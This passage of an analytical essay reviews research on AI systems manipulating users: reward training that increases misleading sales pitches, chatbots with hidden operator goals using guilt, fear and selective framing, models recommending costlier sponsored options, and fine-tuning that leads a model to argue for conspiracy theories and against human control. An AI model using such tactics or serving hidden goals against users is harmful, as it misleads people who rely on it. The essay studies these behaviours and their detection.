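In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether such drift occurs in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each product, the model wrote competing sales pitches based on a real Amazon description. Twenty simulated customers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the pitch they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the winner. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. They did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and news posts for simulated social media users. GPT-4o then checked the texts for misleading or harmful content.

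The results for the second method were:

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

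The rate of bad content rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered both models, both training methods and five kinds of bad content, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. The two exceptions were Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate under both methods. These increases occurred even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

The sales results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is also relative to a low starting rate, and more than 97 per cent of the trained models' pitches passed the check. For Qwen, misrepresentation rose while sales barely changed. Still, Llama's increase of 0.32 percentage points would mean 3,200 more misleading pitches in every million.

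In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. If the case happened to be silicone, a buyer who wanted silicone would be satisfied. She would be in the same position as the woman with the damp flat, because the model had no information about whether its claim was true.

El and Zou also showed pairs of descriptions to real people, who said in 520 of 925 comparisons that the trained Llama's version would make them more likely to buy. Neither test measured buyer welfare, since nobody bought or used anything. The simulated customers had to choose between pitches for the same product and could not decline to buy, so a seller trained this way never receives a signal that no sale would have been better. It might benefit buyers while the shop stocks good products, but if the products got worse, its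 reward would give it no reason to stop selling them.

### Sales agents on real shopping sites

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a large cross-border retail platform, involving 44,614 people who asked a question before deciding whether to buy. In autumn 2023 the platform randomly gave about two thirds of them a chatbot, while the rest received an automatic notice that no customer service was available. The chatbot raised sales by 16.3 per cent by persuading more people to buy, about 7.3 per cent instead of 6.0. Buyers did not spend detectably more each.

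Fang and colleagues caution that higher sales could reflect distorted choices, so they also looked at returns over the following year and at customer ratings. The chatbot had no detectable effect on returns. The share of four- and five-star ratings rose by 4.5 per cent, though the statistical evidence for that increase is weak. These results are evidence against widespread regret, but they are a poor substitute for measuring whether buyers were better off. People often keep a disappointing product because returning it is a nuisance. Someone in a dry flat may never discover that her dehumidifier is useless, because it still collects some water.

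The comparison group got no help, so some of the gain probably came from answering questions that had stopped people from buying. The data can't separate this effect from persuasion, and the platform did not share the conversations. Across the platform's AI tools, newer and less active customers responded most, either because they had the most to learn or because they were the easiest to sway. The experiments also held prices constant and lasted two months at most, so they can't show whether customers would still be satisfied if the platform told the chatbot to push the most profitable products. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform during the project, and a third was its employee.

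A larger trial comes from a company that sells such an agent. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports on Javo, a model trained on commercial conversations. Between May and September 2026, 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to a similar agent based on GPT-5.2, to no agent or, at some sites, to human chat staff. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10 per cent compared with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo turned 21.6 per cent more into buyers or qualified leads than the GPT-5.2 agent did, and about as many as human staff did.

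Returns were 4.0 per cent with Javo and 4.1 per cent with no agent, and complaints did not rise. Human auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15 per cent of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56 per cent for the GPT-5.2 agent. On these figures, an agent can sell more while making fewer unsupported claims. However, Tannenbaum is the company's founder, and nobody preregistered the trial or independently reviewed its statistics. Like Fang and colleagues, he measured sales and signs of dissatisfaction but did not follow up with buyers to see whether they had needed what they bought.

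Javo's good conduct may depend on examples that the company added to its sales training. The main training favoured replies that came before a booking, a lead or a stated wish to buy. The added examples taught the model not to invent discounts or make claims that were absent from the catalogue. Without them, the model scored 7.13 out of 10 with simulated customers instead of 7.01, a difference small enough to be chance. But its success on a test of following store policy and completing customers' requests fell from 73 to 58 per cent. The reward for sales did not make the model this reliable, and a company that dropped the added examples would see little change in its sales score, or perhaps a slight improvement.

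### When the profit moves to another product

Shops often change their suppliers and margins. Suppose the shop switches to a weaker dehumidifier that helps only 70 buyers in 100 instead of 80, but earns the shop twice as much per sale. If the agent's pitch still persuades everyone, sales stay at 100 and profits double. The buyers' average result falls from a gain of $12 to a loss of $2, although the agent hasn't changed, and the shop's sales figures don't show this loss.

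An operator can also redirect an agent without retraining it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether the system had favoured any books, and if so which. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The detection score in the table is the average of these scores.

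| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot displayed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbots only displayed sponsored books first, they described all the books in much the same way. When instructed to persuade, the same models promoted the sponsored books and neglected the others. They rarely invented facts. Adding caveats to the other books and describing them dully were the tactics most strongly associated with success. A model can therefore redirect a buyer with statements that are each defensible, which makes an aim to mislead hard to prove from the transcript. The model instructed to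 hide its persuasion did have an aim to conceal, but it persuaded fewer people than the more open one.

Books were sponsored at random, so the persuasion did not track readers' reasons for preferring one book to another, even if many of them liked the book they got. Salvi and colleagues tried to measure the value of the choice by offering each participant $1 instead of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups that had faced persuasion and by a non-significant 1.2 points in the search group.

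Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models created real conviction. The $1 offer is one of the few attempts in this literature to measure how much buyers valued their purchase, but it is crude. Nearly everyone took the money when a pilot offered $2, so the test could show only whether someone valued a book at more or less than a dollar. The design also limited the possible harm, because the chatbot's search tool picked the five books that best matched the reader's request and then made one of them the sponsored book. Promoting one of five suitable products may do buyers little harm, but the same persuasion would harm them more if the sponsor paid for the worst of the five.

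*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined conflicts of that kind. In one test, models chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored flight at nearly twice the price, after an instruction that only mildly favoured the sponsor. According to a summary by the marketing site Goodie, 18 of 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28 per cent. No real passenger took part, but the price difference directly measures what following the recommendation would cost. The spread between models also matters to a shop whose agent treats buyers well today, because if the shop's interests changed, some models would still protect many buyers while others would mostly recommend whatever earned the shop more.

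Buyers have some defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models, and found that a short request from the user removed the sponsor's advantage in every one. With the options side by side, a buyer can see that one flight costs twice as much as the other. Such requests did not solve the problem when the sponsored product was itself harmful. Similarly, a table comparing dehumidifiers would help the woman in the dry flat find the best one, but it wouldn't show her that she doesn't need any of them.

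## Manipulative tactics that change no one's mind

A manipulative message can fail to change its target's mind. Suppose a man asks a free chatbot whether his town should build a tram line, which he supports at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. The resident who set up the chatbot opposes the tram line and has secretly instructed the chatbot to turn users against it. The chatbot replies that the tram will take money from disabled children and asks whether he could live with that. He finds the question silly, and his support stays at 70.

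The case meets the intent criterion if the chatbot chose guilt as a way to carry out the instruction. It doesn't meet the incentive criterion, because training never rewarded turning people against trams and the resident earns nothing from the chatbot. It also doesn't meet a counterfactual version of the effect criterion, because the man is no worse off than he would have been without the reply. Under Tarsney's version, the verdict depends on how the line affects other users, whom it may tend to mislead even though it didn't work on this man.

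The wording of the instruction matters too. If the resident had written "make them feel guilty", the chatbot might have used guilt just to comply, without treating it as a means to anything. When an instruction gives only the goal, the chatbot decides whether to use guilt.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared these two kinds of instruction in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and used the company's own Gemini 3 Pro.

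Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the question might be whether police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't. About a third then read flip cards, and the rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Finally, everyone gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

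Everyone got a one-sided case, including the people who read the cards. Gemini always had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one option. In one condition it was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other it was instead instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

A language model then checked Gemini's replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics: guilt, fear, maligning other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, sowing doubt about the user's surroundings, and sowing doubt about the user's own perception. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when Gemini was instructed to use such tactics and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. These rates are approximate because the checking model made mistakes. It was correct about 95 per cent of the time on clear examples labelled by outside experts,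 but only 57 per cent of the time on a set chosen for its difficult cases.

The 8.8 per cent matters more for the tram case because Gemini used those tactics without being asked to. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations in which a language model played the user. Tactics appeared in 22.3 per cent of Gemini's replies when it had only a hidden goal, and in 1.9 per cent when it was instructed to help the user reach a decision. The hidden goal therefore seems to lead to the tactics. This is consistent with Gemini choosing them as a means to that goal, although a habit from training could also explain it.

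The counts that Akbulut and colleagues publish give these rates of belief change:

| Subject | Change | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy | Hardened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance | Switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance | Hardened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health | Switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
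| Health | Hardened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

"Switched sides" covers people who started out opposed to the message and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Hardened" covers people who started out neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

In public policy, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. About half of the people who initially disagreed with the version that used them more never crossed the midpoint. Some of them may still have moved toward its position, since going from 20 to 45 doesn't count as a switch.

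The gap between 46 and 49 per cent isn't significant, but with roughly 500 people in each group, it is compatible with anything from about 3 fewer switches per 100 people with the tactics to about 10 more. The experiment therefore rules out a very large advantage for the tactics in public policy, but not a moderate one.

The other two subjects do show some advantage. In finance, the instruction to use tactics significantly increased hardening but not switching. In health, it significantly increased switching, while the version with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards and hardened fewer people. The study therefore doesn't show that manipulative tactics never work.

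Conversations with Gemini also affected some of what people did. The share who signed a policy petition was 34 per cent after reading the cards, 39 per cent after conversations with the hidden goal alone, and 40 per cent after conversations with both the hidden goal and the tactics. In finance, 52 per cent of card readers invested an extra bonus in their chosen strategy, compared with 60 and 62 per cent in the two Gemini groups. Donations to policy campaigns did not differ significantly, nor did anything that the health participants did.

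Akbulut and colleagues then looked at individual tactics. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it maligned other groups or raised doubts about the people and institutions around the user. No tactic had a significant association with signing or donating. These are correlations, and the one for guilt could easily reflect reverse causation, because a model may appeal to guilt when a user is already resisting. The man with the tram would be an example if the chatbot had first tried two honest arguments on him.

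### What the design can separate

The experiments vary the tactics but always give Gemini a hidden goal, so they can separate tactics from effects but not intent from effects. Comparing Gemini with the cards doesn't isolate intent either, since only Gemini can answer questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this back-and-forth may explain the large effects in finance, where it could have helped people with the technical details. They also found that the health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which would make Gemini look weaker in health.

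Even the comparison between the two AI conditions has a confound. Only one of them included the instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive, so the extra switching in health might have come from false claims rather than from fear or guilt. The automated check for tactics covered only the policy conversations, so it can't show which explanation is right.

The changes in belief are not harms, either. Gemini promoted the steady fund in some conversations and the risky one in others. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all fictional, and participants could lose at most a bonus of a few dollars. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change. They also found that results from one country often did not carry over to another. In health and policy, Indian participants hardened their views less often than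 others but were more likely to act.

An earlier experiment did vary the goal. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each participant consulted a neutral agent that tried to help them, an agent with a hidden objective, or an agent with both a hidden objective and a list of psychological strategies.

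In decisions about money, people moved to a harmful option in 28 per cent of cases with the neutral agent, 61 per cent with the hidden objective and 60 per cent with the added strategies. (The paper's abstract gives 36 per cent for the neutral agent.) For emotional problems, the figures were 13, 42 and 42 per cent. The hidden objective clearly increased harmful choices, but adding the list of strategies made no detectable difference.

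This result doesn't show that tactics are irrelevant. The agent without a list of strategies could still use tactics of its own, and the agent with a list mostly chose pleasant ones. It tried to make people feel good in 30 per cent of its replies about money and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems, but used guilt trips in only 2 and 5 per cent, so the experiment is a poor test of guilt trips. The strategies may also have made people suspicious. In the decisions about money, 29 per cent of people who faced the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13 per cent of those who faced the agent with only the hidden objective.

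### Detecting tactics and detecting changed minds

If manipulative tactics do not reliably change beliefs, a program that detects those tactics shouldn't be very good at finding the people whose beliefs changed. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Puppet Master* with 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful or benevolent, and a set of manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

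The researchers had GPT-4o score each conversation on nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation, deception and persuasion. Eight were practically uncorrelated with the size of the belief change, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, reached 0.14. Another model might do somewhat better with the same instructions.

An honest argument can change people's beliefs a lot and a lie may not change them at all, so it isn't surprising that a lie detector fails to predict how far people move. Shen and colleagues accept that detecting lies and predicting belief change are different tasks, but they conclude that safety work should shift from detecting tactics to auditing the effect on beliefs. That follows only if changed beliefs are what we object to, and such an audit would find no effect in the case of the man with the tram.

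There is also no reliable way yet to run such an audit without asking people. Shen and colleagues had four language models predict each person's final rating from the conversation and the starting rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, and the predictions were typically off by about 20 points. Part of the correlation may come from the method, because both changes are measured from the same starting rating. Someone who starts at 95 has almost no room to go up, so a model could do better than chance without reading the conversation.

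Whether a tactic works also depends on what the user knows about it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice while it pursued a harmful hidden goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards high-risk decisions. About half of them used an interface that warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface also tagged replies that used a tactic and let users open an explanation of the tactic and the goal behind it. On average, people moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it.

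The interface could tag tactics because the chatbot wrote a plan before each reply, naming any tactic and hidden incentive it was about to use. The resident with the tram chatbot would be unlikely to supply such a plan. The researchers also tried to label tactics from the text alone, but two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model's labels agreed little with either researcher's. Since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the same warnings would put people off honest advice. The interface also revealed the goals and the tactics together, so knowing the goal alone might have been enough to protect people.

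### Whether a failed attempt is a wrong

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. *Process harm* is the attempt to bypass someone's ability to think a matter through, and they hold that manipulation always involves it. *Outcome harm* occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that is against their interests. The tram case involves process harm but no outcome harm. Someone who rejects the idea of process harm would say that the chatbot's reply is only evidence of a risk, because a line that fails on this man might work on someone else.

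There is a good case that the attempt is wrong in itself. Suppose a con man phones a pensioner, claims to be from her bank, and asks for her password. She hangs up and loses nothing, but she can reasonably resent the call, and not only because he will try someone else next. The man with the tram has a similar but milder complaint. He asked for help with a question and was secretly given campaign material designed to persuade him whether or not the tram was a bad idea.

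The DISARM experiment also supports this view. The chatbot had the same kind of goal and the same instructions in both groups, but it influenced people much less when they could see what it was doing. The warnings made users harder to manipulate, but it would be odd to say they made the chatbot less manipulative.

A defender of the risk view can accept all this and still say that the chatbot is dangerous to anyone who hasn't been warned. To separate the two views, we need a tactic that would never work on anybody. Suppose the line about disabled children is so clumsy that every user laughs at it. On the risk view, the only remaining objection is that the line is rude. On the other view, the resident still tried to influence people without their knowledge, and he did no harm only because his chatbot was incompetent.

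The second description seems more accurate, but "process harm" is an awkward name for it, because harm normally leaves someone worse off and this man is no worse off. "Wrong" is the better word. In his case the wrong is small, and the resident is mostly responsible for it. The developer shares some of the responsibility if its model readily uses guilt whenever an operator gives it a hidden goal.

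Even if attempts to manipulate people are wrong, a tactic isn't necessarily wrong because it is on a checklist. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear only if it exaggerates a danger or makes one up, so a chatbot that truthfully tells a smoker what smoking does isn't counted. Their definition of an appeal to guilt has no such condition. It covers making people feel that they have hurt others, which is sometimes true and worth telling them. A chatbot that persuades someone to apologise to a friend could therefore be counted as using a manipulative tactic.

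### What to test before release

Akbulut and colleagues give two reasons for testing a model for manipulation attempts before its release. Attempts can hurt people whether or not they work, and they might predict what the model will do to people afterwards. The study's results weaken the second reason, since using more tactics did not reliably change more minds, but they don't affect the first.

If a manipulative attempt is wrong in itself, a developer can count attempts in test conversations and try to reduce them without first proving that they work. If an attempt is only evidence of a risk, the count means little until trials with people show which tactics change minds, on which subjects and in which countries. Under the second view, a model that often used guilt to no effect could pass, while a polite one that moved many people towards bad decisions would fail.

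Trials with people can miss small effects that add up across many users. Suppose a guilt-laden reply changes the mind of one user in 200. In a trial with 500 people in each group, that is two or three people, too few to distinguish from chance. Among ten million users, it is 50,000. Researchers also can't ethically cause serious harm to measure it, which is why Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and invented products. Waiting for proof of harm would therefore mean releasing the model first, so even someone who holds the risk view has a reason to count attempts.

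But a developer who counted only attempts could make things worse. If the correlations reflect real effects, penalising fear and guilt would remove the tactics that change the fewest minds and leave the model to rely on others. The booking assistant made a similar switch when it stopped lying and began talking users out of their trips. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, an AI with a hidden objective harmed people's choices as much without a list of tactics as with one.

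A release test should therefore also examine how the model responds to a hidden goal. The developer could give it the tram instruction and record whether it refuses, tells the user about the instruction, argues honestly or tries to make the user feel guilty. The developer could then run the same conversations with no hidden goal for comparison. GPT-5.2 might do well on such a test, since it mostly argued against conspiracy theories when researchers had instructed it to promote them.

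## Users misled with neither incentive nor aim

A user can be misled even when nobody has tried to mislead them. Suppose a man asks a free chatbot whether to sign the lease on a flat he saw that afternoon. The chatbot, whose training text included thousands of letting agents' web pages, replies, "Good flats go within hours. Wait until tomorrow and you'll lose it." He signs that evening. A second visit would have shown him that the heating doesn't work, and getting out of the lease costs him £900.

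The developer earns nothing from leases and never rewarded the chatbot for hurrying people. The chatbot has no aim of getting the user to sign, and wrote the line only because similar sentences often follow similar questions in its training text. The case counts as manipulation only under the effect criterion, because the user is £900 worse off than he would have been with a plain answer.

### Imitated text

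In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues call imitation the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model. Novels and web pages contain plenty of manipulative text, and developers struggle to filter it out of training data because it can be subtle.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, had four models write 1,080 parts of online shops, such as shopping carts and sign-up forms. When the instructions didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5 per cent of the parts contained at least one deceptive design. The instructions did ask for parts that closely resembled real shops, which often use such designs, but copying doesn't fully explain the result. In an earlier survey of human-made shopping sites, 91 per cent of the deceptive designs played on social pressure or common biases, for example with low-stock messages, compared with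 14 per cent of the models' deceptive designs. Most of the models' other deceptive designs steered shoppers through colour, layout or missing information.

In the lease case, "error" describes what the chatbot did better than "manipulation" does. "Manipulation" may suit whoever first wrote such lines to fill flats, but that person wasn't writing to this man. The chatbot's reply may have been an excellent prediction of what a web page would say, but it was bad advice. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes a similar fault in GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which could give answers that were true in a context common in its training text but false in the user's. Good flats may go within hours in a crowded capital, but in this man's town they stand empty for months.

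"Negligence by the developer" is the better description if the developer knew, or should have known, that its model does this and could have checked with reasonable effort. The label affects how the developer fixes the problem. A developer that treats the reply as a factual error may correct the claim about flats and leave the same pressure in answers about cars and pensions. One that suspects manipulation may look for a reward or a plan and stop when it finds neither. One that asks what it should have tested can search for false urgency across many subjects, then filter the training text or train the model to stop.

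### Chance outputs during exploration

A system that learns from reward has to try outputs whose results it doesn't yet know, which researchers call *exploration*. For example, an app might pick a random wording for one reminder in every thousand. If one of these reads "Your account has a problem", a user might think her money is at risk and cancel her bank card the day before a holiday.

Carroll and colleagues use exploration to argue against leaving intent out of a definition of manipulation. If a system does something covert and harmful while exploring, it seems to have done so by accident, even if its reward would favour the behaviour. They also point out that a system with random initial settings, which no reward has shaped, could with extremely low probability behave as manipulatively as any system can.

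"Error" is the right word for the single reminder. But if the app sends ten million reminders a day, 10,000 of them have random wording. If one in 200 of those is false and alarming, 50 people receive one every day. The developer can predict that this will happen to some users, even if it can't predict which ones, so "negligence" describes its decision to experiment on real users without limits.

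The remedy is to approve the wordings or test them on simulated users before the app sends them. Retraining the app's usual policy would not help, since that policy would never have chosen the message. The developer also has to act before the next round of training. If alarmed users open the app more often and the reward counts openings, training can make the app send such messages regularly, as happened with guilt in the bedtime case.

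### True statements that imply something false

Carroll and colleagues give an example of manipulation by telling the truth, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent plane crashes. That speaker has an aim, but an assistant could produce the same list without one. For example, a woman might tell an assistant that she is flying tomorrow and ask for the latest aviation news. If it accurately describes three crashes, she could conclude that flying has become dangerous, stay at home and lose her £180 fare.

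The list of crashes is hard to call an "error" because every sentence in it is true. The fault is that it leaves out how many flights landed safely, which a developer could easily miss. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether models avoid false statements, using 817 questions on which people often hold false beliefs. It counts even a true but irrelevant answer as truthful, so the list of crashes would pass.

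A developer that sells news summaries and checks only whether each sentence is true is arguably negligent. It could also ask readers what they concluded, and then have the assistant add the number of safe flights instead of hiding the crashes. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) takes a step toward this by comparing models' summaries with the original text and looking for changes in framing. Such changes can occur even when nobody asks for persuasion. It would be reasonable to call the crash list manipulation if the assistant had chosen it to keep the reader at home, but here that label would lead an investigator to search for a motive when the summary only lacked the number of safe flights.

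### Whether imitation is an incentive after all

The lease case arguably does involve an incentive. Developers train a language model to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for predicting the training text badly, and copying the text's habits reduces that loss. Carroll and colleagues count a lower loss as an incentive, just like a higher reward, and they name imitation of manipulative text as a reason to examine the whole training set-up, including the data. On this broad reading, the lease case also meets the incentive criterion.

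To calculate the size of this incentive, suppose 30 of every 100 training passages about leases continue with a line urging haste. The usual loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the continuation that appeared.

| Probability the model gives to the urgent line | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 1.64 |

Training therefore raises the model's rate from 5 to 30 per cent, but penalises it for going higher. The companion chatbot's reward had no such limit, so the chatbot came to use guilt in nearly all its farewells. Training a model to imitate text tends to reproduce pressure at roughly the rate found in that text, while rewarding it for users' reactions can amplify the pressure.

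Lin and colleagues also adopt the broad reading. When GPT-3 multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812, it made a plain mistake, because nothing in its training favoured that answer. When it claimed that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis, it repeated something people often write. They call this an *imitative falsehood* and hold that the training objective "actually incentivizes a false answer". They expected larger models, which fit their training text better, to make fewer plain mistakes but repeat popular falsehoods more often. The largest models they tested were indeed generally the least truthful. Some of the questions may have exposed weaknesses other than imitation. Most of the models had also learned only to predict text, so the result is better evidence about imitation than about current chatbots.

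A narrower reading of the incentive criterion requires the reward to depend on changing a person. Training by imitation does not meet this requirement, because the training text is fixed and no reader takes part. The loss would be the same if every future user ignored the line about flats, so there is no instrumental control incentive.

The survey *AI Deception* (2023) calls imitation deceptive, meaning that it systematically causes false beliefs "as a means to achieve an outcome other than the truth". But the user's false belief is a by-product of a model that has already learned to predict text, not a means to predicting it.

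The narrow reading is better for deciding whether the lease case is manipulation, since the broad one would also find an incentive behind every recipe and apology that the model copies. The broad reading is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a larger model will still have the problem, which it probably will if it learns from the same text in the same way. The two readings differ less if the developer then trains the model on users' ratings, because people's reactions now affect the score.

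### Models that persuade without being asked

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would start persuading people without being told to. The study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 600 claims ranging from harmless facts to incitements to violence. A simulated user doubted each claim, and another language model judged whether Qwen's reply tried to persuade the user to accept it.

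The researchers first tried *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. They pushed the model towards evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas, and then towards persuasion itself, but none of this reliably increased its attempts to persuade. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, did. One set of examples showed a stereotypically evil assistant. Another contained arguments on harmless topics, from which the researchers had removed all 280 deceptive ones. The table gives the share of first replies that tried to persuade the user of three kinds of claim:

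| Kind of claim | Original model | After harmless persuasion | After the evil persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

After training on harmless factual arguments, the model told a user who condemned kidnapping and torture that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary. This is good evidence for the imitation route, because the model received no reward for changing anyone's mind, and it shows that a habit of arguing can spread from harmless subjects to harmful ones.

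The experiment used one small model, and its measure missed attempts to argue against a claim. No people took part, so Chang and colleagues measured attempts to persuade, not their effects. They describe an attempt as showing a model's "intent or propensity" to persuade, but their results support only propensity. A company that fine-tunes a model to recommend products should also test it on subjects other than shopping. Skipping those tests looks more like negligence once the risk is known.

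Models also use persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, starting from questions posted on Reddit. All but 3 of the 7,657 replies they analysed contained at least one technique. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common technique, found in 68.9 per cent of replies, was an appeal to logic. Framing came second at 34.3 per cent.

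Only 63.4 per cent of people's replies on Reddit used any technique, but people appealed to negative emotions more often than the models did and sometimes used threats, which the models never did. A chatbot that only imitated internet text would presumably threaten people occasionally. Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to avoid such techniques. The lease line may therefore be rarer in a current chatbot than its training text would imply, while framing, which is harder to notice, remains common.

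### Intentions defined by behaviour

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, January 2026) proposes a taxonomy of ten "hidden intentions" in language models, including false consensus, commercial manipulation, emotional manipulation and strategic vagueness. It defines a hidden intention as a covert, goal-directed pattern of behaviour, whether the pattern comes from training or someone planted it. The paper uses "intention" in a "strictly functional and behavioural" sense and says it analyses models through their effects on users.

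To test whether such patterns can be detected, they built systems that displayed them when a prompt touched on a chosen topic. They then asked ten language models to judge the replies. GPT-4.1 judged 89 per cent correctly when told which pattern to look for, and 80 per cent when not told. Without that hint, OpenAI's o3 missed 52 per cent of the hidden intentions, while Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66 per cent of the innocent replies.

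False alarms matter even more when manipulation is rare. In one category, GPT-4.1 caught 99 per cent of the cases but flagged 24 per cent of innocent replies. If 5 replies in 1,000 are manipulative, it will raise about 5 correct alarms and 239 false ones. (The paper gives nearly the same counts for a rate of 5 per cent, but they fit a rate of 0.5 per cent.)

The researchers also looked for the ten patterns in publicly available models, using five prompts per category designed to bring them out. Every model they tested in a category produced at least one example. This shows that the patterns exist outside the laboratory, but not how often they occur.

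This definition refers to effects but still differs from an effect criterion, because Srivastav and colleagues did not measure what happened to any user. Their annotators and judges looked for patterns in text, so the method is closer to counting manipulative tactics. It would flag the guilt-laden line about the tram, which harmed nobody, and could pass a polite answer that led someone to a bad decision.

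It also differs from the intent criterion. The lease line could count as emotional manipulation, a category that includes urgency, even though the chatbot had no aim. Another category covers false information that a model spreads inadvertently from its training data, which the word "intention" does not describe well. A behavioural definition could capture aims if it required the system to change its methods when they stopped working, but nobody applied such a test here. The aim behind the built systems belonged to the researchers who programmed the behaviour.

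### An incentive that the system never acts on

Conversely, a system can be rewarded for influencing people but never do so. Suppose a price-comparison site rewards a small AI assistant each time a user switches energy supplier. An honest message gets 12 users in 100 to switch, and one with a false deadline gets 14. The assistant has tried each message on only 200 people. On average, the false deadline would get 28 switches and the honest message 24, but more than a quarter of the time the honest message would do at least as well by chance. That happens here, so the assistant settles on the honest message.

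Nobody is misled, and the assistant has no plan to mislead anyone. Only the incentive criterion flags this case, because the false deadline still earns more reward on average. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the reasons a system may not pursue an incentive. If the site instead tries each message on 20,000 people, the false deadline is expected to produce 2,800 switches and the other message 2,400. Chance will almost never hide a difference that large, so the assistant learns to lie even though the reward is the same.

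The assistant might instead be too weak to influence anyone, and then there would strictly be no incentive yet. Making the model more fluent could create an incentive even if the reward stayed the same. Having it plan over a longer period could also create one, because a recommender trained to get the next click receives no reward for building a habit that takes weeks to form.

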